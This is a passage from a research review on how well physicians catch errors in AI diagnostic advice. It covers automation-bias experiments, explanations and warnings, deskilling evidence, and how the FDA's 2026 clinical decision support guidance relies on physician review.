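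Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% (10 cancers) when they worked alone, but only 39% (5 or 6) when they had the AI's prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers fixated less often and for less time on these cases when they had the AI. This may explain the drop, since they seem to have searched less thoroughly rather than found the cancers and decided that they were harmless.

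This study is better evidence of harm than the comparison by Dratsch and colleagues because the same people read the same mammograms with and without the software, though ten readers is a small sample. If software missed 10 of every 100 cancers, then at the rates in this study readers would find about seven of those ten working alone and about four using the software. A screening programme would have to weigh those three additional missed cancers against any extra ones the software helps readers find among the other 90.

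### Rejecting correct advice

Some specialists take little notice of a machine's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After rating each lesion, the dermatologists saw a simulated AI system's rating and could revise their own. The researchers had told them that the system was about 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 lesions.

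The dermatologists changed very few answers. They abandoned only 14% of their correct judgements after wrong advice, but they also corrected only 10% of their wrong ones after correct advice. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point, whereas copying the system's answers would have raised it by about 15.

| | Eardrum photographs (Hedman and colleagues) | Skin lesions (Küper and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
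| Right at first, then followed wrong advice | 174 of 322 (54%) | 82 of 569 (14%) |
| Wrong at first, and stayed wrong despite correct advice | 746 of 1,530 (49%) | 1,245 of 1,384 (90%) |
| Accuracy before the advice | 64% | 64% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 75% | 65% |
| Accuracy of the advice itself | 86% | 79% |

The 49% in the eardrum study is uncertain because the published counts give a final accuracy of 70%, but the study reports 75%. If 75% is correct, participants may have stuck to as few as a third of their wrong answers. The counts for wrong advice do match the reported accuracy.

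The design of the two studies probably explains some of the contrast. The dermatologists' first answer stood unless they changed it, while the participants in the eardrum study had to answer again. The scoring also hid some of the advice's influence. A dermatologist had to rate a malignant lesion above 60 out of 100 to be scored correct, so someone who moved from 30 to 55 after seeing the advice still counted as wrong.

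Specialist knowledge may matter too. An earlier pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, gave 50 general practitioners made-up AI advice about skin lesions. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, a much larger gain than the dermatologists made. But when the advice was wrong, only 10% of them correctly disagreed with the diagnosis. The general practitioners were much more willing than the dermatologists to follow the system.

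Physicians can also fail to benefit from a language model's good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 physicians in which access to GPT-4 did not improve diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the physicians who had access to it.

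According to Sánchez, Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, fixed on their first idea, or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. The trial did not test any of these explanations. The scores are for the quality of the written reasoning, so the model may also have earned points for arguments that physicians had considered but not written down. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later randomized trial, which revealed information to physicians in stages, did find a modest improvement with GPT-4.

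In the eardrum, skin lesion and GPT-4 studies, physicians who had the machine did at least as well as physicians without it, but worse than the machine alone. The researchers chose the machine's accuracy in the first two studies, which partly explains its lead over the physicians. GPT-4's lead came from its actual performance, and newer language models are considerably stronger.

### What the rates imply

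Failing to catch wrong advice and rejecting correct advice both lower the final accuracy, and a short formula combines them. Let m be the share of cases in which the machine is right, r the reader's accuracy in those cases, and w the reader's accuracy when the machine is wrong. Then

final accuracy = m × r + (1 − m) × w

In the eardrum study, the advice was right on 18 of 21 photographs. Participants were 83% accurate on those and 25% accurate on the other three, so the formula gives 0.857 × 83% + 0.143 × 25%, or about 75%, which matches the reported result.

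Suppose a machine is wrong in 5% of cases and readers behave as they did in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The most experienced readers would be right in 80.5% of cases (0.95 × 82.3% + 0.05 × 45.5%), and the least experienced in 76.7%. Both figures are far below the machine's 95%.

Most of the loss comes from cases in which the machine was right. In every 100 mammograms, the machine would be wrong on five, and the most experienced readers would correct about two of them. But they would also give a wrong rating to about 17 of the 95 that the machine had rated correctly. For review to improve on the machine alone, the errors that readers correct must outnumber the correct answers that they spoil:

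(1 − m) × w > m × (1 − r)

Rearranging gives the machine accuracy below which review raises the total:

m < w / (w + 1 − r)

Review by the most experienced radiologists lowers the number of correct ratings if the machine's accuracy is above 0.455 / (0.455 + 0.177), or 72%. The other two studies that report both rates allow the same calculation.

| Readers | Accuracy when the machine is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Final accuracy with a 95% accurate machine | Review raises accuracy only if the machine is below |
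|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, least experienced (Dratsch and colleagues) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 76.7% | 49% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 78.5% | 57% |
| Radiologists, most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 80.5% | 72% |
| Primary care physicians and students (Hedman and colleagues) | 83% | 25% | 80% | 60% |
| Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | 70.5% | 43.9% | 69.1% | 60% |

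Better error detection alone would not solve this problem. If the most experienced radiologists caught every error made by a 95% accurate machine but still got 17.7% of the other cases wrong, their final accuracy would be 83.2%. To match the machine's accuracy while catching 45.5% of its errors, they would have to agree with it in about 97.6% of the cases where it was right. This requirement becomes stricter as machines improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to override by mistake.

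The calculation assumes that readers would treat a 95% accurate machine the same way they treated one that was wrong on 30% of the test cases. They would probably trust the more accurate machine more, which would raise their accuracy when it was right and lower it when it was wrong. A reader who always agreed with it would be 95% accurate and could outscore every reader who checked its diagnoses, but would never catch an error. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well review catches the machine's errors.

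The formula also counts all mistakes equally. A radiologist who catches one missed cancer and recalls several healthy women lowers the number of correct ratings but may do more good than harm. To evaluate a check properly, researchers would have to report how often physicians catch errors that would seriously injure a patient, but few of these studies separate those errors from the rest.

### How far the experiments apply to care

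The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead physicians, but the exact failure rates would probably differ in a hospital. One reason is that the machine was wrong more often than it would be in practice. Its output was wrong in 14% of cases in the eardrum study, 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment, and 47% in the eye-tracking study. Frequent errors might put participants on their guard, in which case physicians would do worse in a hospital.

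Other differences suggest that the check may fail less often in a clinic than in the eardrum study. A physician can examine the patient, look up old results, order another test or ask a colleague. The study's participants had 30 seconds with a photograph and the same one-line history for every child. They could not test whether the eardrum moved, which is an important sign of fluid behind it. Their mistakes also had no consequences for a patient, so they may have taken less care.

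Large trials in ordinary care are more encouraging, although they measure something different. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their screening mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists were missing many cancers because of the AI, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds, but these were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 for standard reading).

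MASAI shows that radiologists using AI can outperform radiologists working without it, even if automation bias causes some errors. The trial was not designed to measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

Some evidence also suggests that physicians in real clinics don't simply copy a language model's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot, PreA. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot, but did little better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also did not differ detectably between consultations with and without it. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show what physicians do when the chatbot is wrong.

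There is not even laboratory evidence on how often physicians miss a hybrid system's errors. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw a suggested category, whereas a hybrid can also show the findings and the rule behind a diagnosis. In the gallbladder example, a physician who saw the outdated creatinine value might recognize the mistake, or might be reassured by the tick next to a correctly applied guideline. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the extracted facts in some cases and in the rules in others. They could then compare how often physicians catch each kind of error with how often they catch the same wrong diagnosis shown without reasons.

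## What makes a physician's check better or worse?

The main safety argument for hybrids is that a physician who can see the rules behind a diagnosis can catch its mistakes. Researchers have shown that correcting a hybrid's intermediate steps can improve its answer. There is much less evidence that physicians notice which steps need correcting. In several experiments, explanations did little or nothing to help people reject wrong advice.

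### Correcting a hybrid's steps

Singh (2026), in *NSIDDx*, makes the strongest case for visible reasoning. Singh designed the system for general practitioners with no specialist to consult, and argues that a less accurate system may serve them better if they can see where it went wrong and overrule it. A language model summarizes the case and proposes diagnoses, and separate software scores each diagnosis against databases of the findings expected in each disease. The physician can add or remove a finding at any point and rerun the scoring.

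The software records a finding as +1 if the patient has it, −1 if the patient denies having it, and 0 if nobody recorded it. Leaving aside findings that count against a disease, the main score is

(expected findings present − expected findings denied) / all findings in the disease's profile

Singh demonstrates this on a published case of sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflammatory cells form in the lungs and other organs. The language model correctly put sarcoidosis first, but sarcoidosis scored −0.024, the lowest of the candidates. The published scores fit a profile of 41 findings, three recorded as present and four as denied, which gives −1/41. The language model had listed seven symptoms as absent, but the case report did not rule out six of them. A reviewer moved sarcoidosis to the top by deleting those six, which raised its score to 3/41, and then adding an enlarged spleen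 that a scan had implied, which raised it to 4/41.

The conflict between the language model and the score helped the reviewer find a real error. But the reviewer was a researcher with the full case report rather than a clinician with a patient, and Singh did not run a user study. The conflict would also be less informative in routine use. On 500 published cases, the language model had the correct disease among its first five suggestions 75% of the time, while the scoring software did so 5% of the time at best. By Singh's count, 97% of the cases had at least one problem that called for the physician to intervene, so warnings about these problems would not help a physician choose which cases to examine closely.

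Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NeRD*, measured how much correcting a model's findings can improve its diagnoses. Their model examines a photograph of a skin lesion, lists about six findings, then states whether the lesion is a melanoma. The team used logical rules, learned from labelled images, to choose which findings the model's training examples should mention. They then took the 73 test images on which the model had made a wrong diagnosis and at least one wrong finding, replaced the wrong findings with correct ones (an average of 2.26 per image), and had the model diagnose again. This raised accuracy on the whole test set of 395 images from 80.8% to 85.8%.

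That gain amounts to 20 images. The model still misdiagnosed the other 53, even after the team had fixed every error in its stated findings. The team took its corrections from the dataset's answer key and made them only on images it already knew the model had misdiagnosed. A physician would have to check the findings on every image and would sometimes change a correct finding.

### Explanations and wrong advice

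In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations from neural models, not hybrids, on 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians judged whether patients with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI suggestions came from deliberately biased models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, half of the clinicians also saw explanatory heatmaps. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The biased suggestions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without a heatmap and by 9.1 points with one, but the difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance.

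Heatmaps did not add much to ordinary AI advice either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%.

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model, but not how the model interpreted it. A hybrid system can show a named finding and the rule that used it, which gives a physician more to disagree with. One small experiment, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested how people respond to such a system's errors. In that system, a neural language model labels sentences in a child's records with autism criteria from DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. A rule then counts the criteria and suggests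 whether the child has autism.

Users could see most of this process. The screen showed the suggested diagnosis, the number of criteria met, and the child's notes with each labelled sentence underlined in its criterion's colour. Users could make the labelling stricter or more lenient with a slider, which updated the suggested diagnosis. The screen did not show the neural model's probability for each label.

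The 21 participants, about half of them still in training, each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without. They made the right decision 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was correct (20 of 32 decisions) and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong (4 of 10). When the suggestion was wrong, the trainees got none of their four decisions right, while the fully trained clinicians got four of six right. These numbers are tiny, and the overall difference in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions was not statistically significant. The wrong suggestions also came from only two children's cases, which may have been harder.

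In one of those two cases, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not, and four of the six people who saw that suggestion decided wrongly. Three of the six who read the same notes without the software also decided wrongly, so the suggestion may not have caused the errors. Still, the case illustrates a weakness of this kind of display: when the neural model misses a relevant sentence, that sentence is not underlined, and the underlined text draws the reader's attention away from it.

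The experiment had no group that saw the suggestion without the underlined evidence, so it can't show whether the evidence made participants better or worse at catching errors. They were about as confident after wrong suggestions as after correct ones, which is a bad sign for a display meant to help them tell the two apart.

Citations can have a similar problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then has a language model answer from the passages it finds. The system is only loosely a hybrid, because the passages inform the answer but do not control it. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the system's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and could then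 change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Whether physicians followed the system depended heavily on how they judged the citations:

| | No passage seemed to support the system's answer | At least one passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

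It was reasonable for physicians to rely on the citations. On questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But wrong answers with plausible citations were very persuasive. Part of the effect may arise because physicians who already lean towards an answer judge its citations more generously. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the 35% figure comes from only 23 decisions.

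The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from a randomized experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked unaided, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which is a language model and not a hybrid: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

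Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify its errors, but their figures give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% of the time without it. The benefit seems to have come mostly from correct diagnoses. Radiologists followed these somewhat more often when they saw the reasoning, and GPT-4 produced more of them when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%).

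Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, giving its top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. A list of five may look complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. This is a concern for programs like DXplain, which also present their results as ranked lists, although a physician consulting DXplain about a case that has already puzzled them may behave differently from a radiologist reading GPT-4's list.

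Developers can also make an explanation less useful by making it more plausible. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural model that recommends insulin doses and a second program that estimates how much each factor contributed to the dose. Specialists reviewed these estimates, and the team added penalties for explanations that conflicted with medical knowledge until the specialists were satisfied. The penalties changed the explanation but not the dose. If the neural model had relied on something medically absurd, the penalties could have removed the evidence that would have alerted a physician.

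Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with this system, while senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed, and both groups became more confident. It is a problem that senior clinicians became more confident without becoming more accurate, because they are presumably the ones expected to catch a dangerous dose.

Many evaluations of explanations do not test whether they help physicians catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases where the advice was correct. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, report that their hybrid's written explanations scored 0.807 on measures of explanation quality, against 0.558 for a standard chart of influential factors. A clear, well-sourced explanation of a wrong prediction could score just as well on these measures.

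### Warnings about particular cases

A warning can direct the physician's attention to the advice that most needs checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial of 72 physicians with training in AI. They reused the design of their earlier trial, planting serious errors in three of the six written cases, but took the recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1.

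One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

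If the whole benefit came from the three cases with planted errors, it would be about 15 points on those cases. That would be a large improvement, but the interval is wide, so the true effect could be small. The overall score also doesn't separate better rejection of wrong advice from better use of good advice. Because the group received the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, the trial can't establish which of them helped. The ratings seem more likely to matter, since a single accuracy figure is the same for every case.

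The warnings might work less well on a model's natural errors. Other language models may detect a mistake that researchers insert into ChatGPT's answer but miss one that ChatGPT makes itself, if it comes from a gap in knowledge that they share. Expert rules could provide a more independent check, as the conflicting score did in Singh's sarcoidosis case, but they would have to be accurate enough that a conflict usually meant something was wrong with the diagnosis.

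### Diagnosing before seeing the advice

The evidence is mixed on whether reaching their own diagnosis first protects physicians from wrong advice. Participants in the skin-lesion, citation and eardrum studies answered before seeing advice, yet they still abandoned between 14% and 54% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. None of these experiments compared different orders, so the rates might have been higher if the advice had come first.

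A randomized trial by Everett and colleagues compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, physicians diagnosed better under either arrangement than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement clearly outperformed the AI alone. Spitzer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but had minimal effect afterwards.

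A physician who has committed to an answer may be harder to mislead but also harder to correct. The dermatologists seldom changed their answers, whether the advice was good or bad. Forming an opinion before seeing the machine's answer therefore makes most sense when the physician is more accurate than the machine, or when a missed finding would be especially harmful. In the eye-tracking study of mammograms, readers might have found more of the cancers that the AI missed if they had finished searching before its prompts appeared.

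Reading first also gives the hospital a record of what physicians think without the machine. The hospital can then count disagreements and investigate whether the physician or the machine was right, which it can't do if the machine influenced the only recorded diagnosis.

### The effort of checking

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, and found automation bias even in people doing a single task. Researchers had previously thought it arose mainly when people had several tasks to do at once. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis and had high verification complexity, meaning that checking the machine's answer took a lot of mental work. If the difficulty of checking causes the bias, making answers easier to check will help more than telling physicians to be careful.

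Visible rules reduce only some of this work. In the gallbladder example, if the display shows only the rule, the physician can quickly compare the creatinine with the rule's limit but may have to search the laboratory results to confirm that the value is current.

A shorter list of findings is also easier to check, as long as it doesn't leave out the finding that would have changed the diagnosis. The skin-lesion model by Yang and colleagues lists about six findings, whereas a conventional model of the same general type scores all 28 in its vocabulary. The conventional model needed an average of 6.56 corrections per misdiagnosed image, almost three times as many as the Yang model, and the corrections improved its accuracy slightly less.

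In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology specialists estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images with advice from an AI that was not a hybrid system. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led a specialist to abandon a correct initial estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

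People in a hurry may also ignore the machine. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a neural model in Copenhagen that monitored emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a probable cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, the model recognized more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, and did so faster. In a randomized trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't. Hildt suggests that they may have distrusted alerts that came without reasons, but the model's many false alarms could also explain the result. Even if the alerts had included reasons, dispatchers would have had very little time to read them.

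Physicians can save effort by closely checking only the doubtful cases. Hildt describes a British system for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults that combines expert rules with a learned decision tree. A decision tree is not a neural model, so the system is not a strict hybrid. If the two parts disagree, or if the rules find several signs of an overlapping condition such as bipolar disorder, the system refers the patient to a senior psychiatrist. Junior clinicians or specialist nurses can complete the other assessments. The system's accuracy was 95% in one evaluation and 93.6% in another.

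This makes good use of scarce specialists, and the long waits for assessment in Britain are themselves harmful. The risk is that both parts of the system make the same mistake. The system then classifies the patient's case as straightforward and sends it to the least experienced reviewers.

### Learning from outcomes and keeping skills

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians often don't learn from experience when a system is unreliable. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI system had labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

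The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group of patients.

| | Drug works equally well for both groups | Drug does nothing |
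|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

Following the labels made them harder to disprove, because a physician who gave the drug to 89% of 30 patients left only about three untreated, too few to show how patients did without it. But a shortage of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because physicians in the second experiment left an average of 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen most of them recover. They still rated the useless drug at 47.

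The task was highly artificial, and the physicians knew nothing about the disease or the patients except the label, so it was reasonable for them to give the label some weight at first. No group in the experiments saw labels from a human expert, so the results may reflect trust in labels generally rather than in AI. Even so, real patients recover more slowly and for more varied reasons, which should make a bad system harder to spot. A hospital would do better to compare the system's output with outcomes across many patients than to wait for individual physicians to notice a pattern.

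Regular use of a machine may also weaken the skills that physicians need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software, which was not a hybrid, in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

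This result is worrying, but loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with the software, up from 795 in the earlier one, so endoscopists may have been more rushed. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months before. This suggests that workload or a change in the mix of patients contributed to the fall.

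Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to build. Endoscopists may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp, and searched less actively when it was switched off. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Regular sessions without the software could help with either problem, and would let a hospital measure whether its physicians' unaided detection was getting worse.

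## For which tasks is a physician's review held to be enough, and why?

Physician review can work as a safeguard only if the physician can find a mistake and act on it. The physician needs time to check the advice, access to the reasons for it, enough knowledge to judge the case without the machine, the authority to reject the advice, and a chance to correct a mistake before it does lasting harm. No regulator uses exactly this list, but US and European rules contain versions of most of it. These rules apply to decision support in general and have no separate category for hybrid systems.

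### Five conditions for an adequate check

Two examples from the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) show why a physician's review needs time. One program compares the records of a patient with end-stage kidney disease against treatment guidelines and lists the options. The physician can read the guideline before choosing. Another indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke center. The patient may lose brain tissue while a physician checks that advice, so a thorough check could do more harm than a quick one.

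The guidance also gives examples of what it means for a physician to see the basis for a recommendation. One program ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It gives the physician the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, and the studies that best match the patient. A similar program ranks treatments for depression but provides neither the reports nor the matching studies. Even with plenty of time, a physician using the depression program can't tell whether the top-ranked treatment worked in patients similar to their own.

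Seeing the grounds for a diagnosis doesn't help a physician much if they couldn't judge the case alone. A physician who can read an electrocardiogram can check a program's report of atrial fibrillation against the tracing, but can't use the tracing to check the neural model that looks for a weakly pumping heart. Singh's system for general practitioners is a harder case because they can inspect its scores, but a practitioner who has never seen sarcoidosis may not know which findings to doubt.

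Reviewers need the authority to reject a machine's answer in practice as well as on paper. Clinicians who use DreaMed Advisor can change or reject the insulin settings it proposes. Staff at naviHealth, a US company that manages rehabilitation care for insurers, seem to have had less freedom. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers expected them to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted. The company said the algorithm did not decide coverage. Even so, reviewers who must justify every disagreement with a machine will probably agree with it too often.

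A physician can usually correct a poor choice of insulin settings at the next adjustment, but often can't undo a poor decision about a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. The drug can cause bleeding in the brain, and withholding it from someone who needs it can leave them permanently disabled.

### Software that US law leaves to the physician

In the United States, physician review can take the place of regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a medical device, and the FDA does not oversee it as one, if it meets four criteria:

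1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

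The criteria concern what the developer intends the software to do. The fourth contains the argument for physician review, which is that the government does not need to examine the software first if professionals can examine the reasons and decide for themselves.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in testing. It also recommends showing how the logic applied to the particular patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. A hybrid with a readable symbolic layer is well suited to this. An FDA official said at a public briefing, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software using large language models may also meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review.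 The law firm Covington notes that the guidance itself does not explain how AI products could do so.

The guidance recommends warning the physician about missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. This warning would not catch the outdated creatinine in the gallbladder example, because the value was present and plausible. The physician might notice it if the software showed the date of each measurement, as the software in the guidance's chronic lung disease example does.

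The first criterion fits the argument for review less well. The pleural effusion system described earlier would fail it because its neural network analyzes an X-ray. Few kinds of advice are easier to check, since the physician can look at the same X-ray, see the rule, and disagree, but the software is still a device. FDA notes that it has regulated such products for many years, and the 2016 law did not change this. A hybrid that starts from the radiologist's written report could meet the criterion, because the guidance treats a report as medical information.

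Software that fails a criterion counts as a device, and the company may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it, depending on the risk. For example, the guidance classifies software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device, and the product that grew out of TREWS has FDA clearance. Physicians still review its alerts, but the FDA has also examined the product.

### What changed in January 2026

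The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance sets out for developers how the agency interprets the law, but it is not legally binding.

The largest change concerns software that gives only one answer. In 2022 the FDA interpreted "recommendations" in the third criterion to mean a list of options. According to Covington, developers seemed to need a list even where only one option made clinical sense. Software with a single output still fails the third criterion under the new guidance. But if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. Such software is still legally a device, so the description of it as non-device in *Automation Bias and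 Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, is not quite right. The FDA could change its policy without changing the statute.

The old insistence on giving physicians a list of diagnoses probably did little to protect patients. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 misled radiologists most often when it gave them a ranked list of five diagnoses, even though a list might seem to leave more room for the physician's judgement.

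The FDA also changed how it deals with urgency. In 2022 it treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion, and critics objected that the statute contains nothing about time. The agency now considers urgency under the fourth criterion, reasoning that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Covington concludes that the overall approach is the same, and for most products it is. But the change affects enforcement discretion, which covers only software that meets the fourth criterion. Software that makes an urgent recommendation therefore cannot qualify, even when that recommendation is the only sensible one.

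The guidance illustrates these policies with pairs of similar programs:

| Software the FDA does not intend to regulate as a device | Similar software that it does | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Too little time to consider the basis |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury | The patient may need immediate treatment |
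| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | Staff would use it to escalate care immediately |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and recent treatment | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | It analyzes a signal |
| Summarizes a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyzes the image to produce the findings | It analyzes an image |

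The two cardiovascular programs could use the same inputs, and a physician could understand both calculations equally well. They differ only in how soon the physician must act. If a program predicts a heart attack in the coming years, the physician can repeat the blood pressure reading, ask about smoking, and discuss treatment at the next visit, but if it predicts one by tomorrow, the physician has to decide now whether to admit the patient.

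However, an FDA official said at the briefing that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail the fourth criterion. Use in intensive care does not automatically make software a device either. The agency has never defined "time-critical", as Covington complains, and its examples don't supply a consistent cutoff. One example it counts as time-critical is a program that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate, although a physician might have a day or more to respond.

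The FDA also justifies its position by saying that automation bias increases in urgent situations, because people can't adequately consider other information. Cooley calls this claim controversial. Physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and the FDA's only citation is a 2004 paper published by an aeronautics institute. The medical evidence is also thin. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. The FDA's policy doesn't depend on this claim, though, because showing physicians the reasons can't be the safeguard if they have no time to read them, whether or not they become more biased.

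A bigger weakness is that developers can meet the fourth criterion without showing that physicians catch mistakes. The guidance says some developers may need usability testing, but when asked what evidence would be suitable, the FDA official replied that the agency had no specific recommendations. A developer could therefore supply every source and explanation the guidance recommends, and physicians might still accept wrong answers, as they did when Chanda and colleagues showed them plausible citations.

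The criteria also depend little on how much harm a mistake could do. The program that ranks cancer drugs meets all four, even though the wrong chemotherapy can cause lasting injury. However, the statute lets the government regulate a particular software function as a device if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Ranking software by possible harm

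Other regulators start with the harm that software could do. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national agencies, published a framework that ranks software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's output. Software "treats or diagnoses" if staff will act on its output immediately or soon. It "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" care if it offers options or background that won't trigger prompt action. Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients. The table also shows, in brackets, the corresponding device class according to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group.

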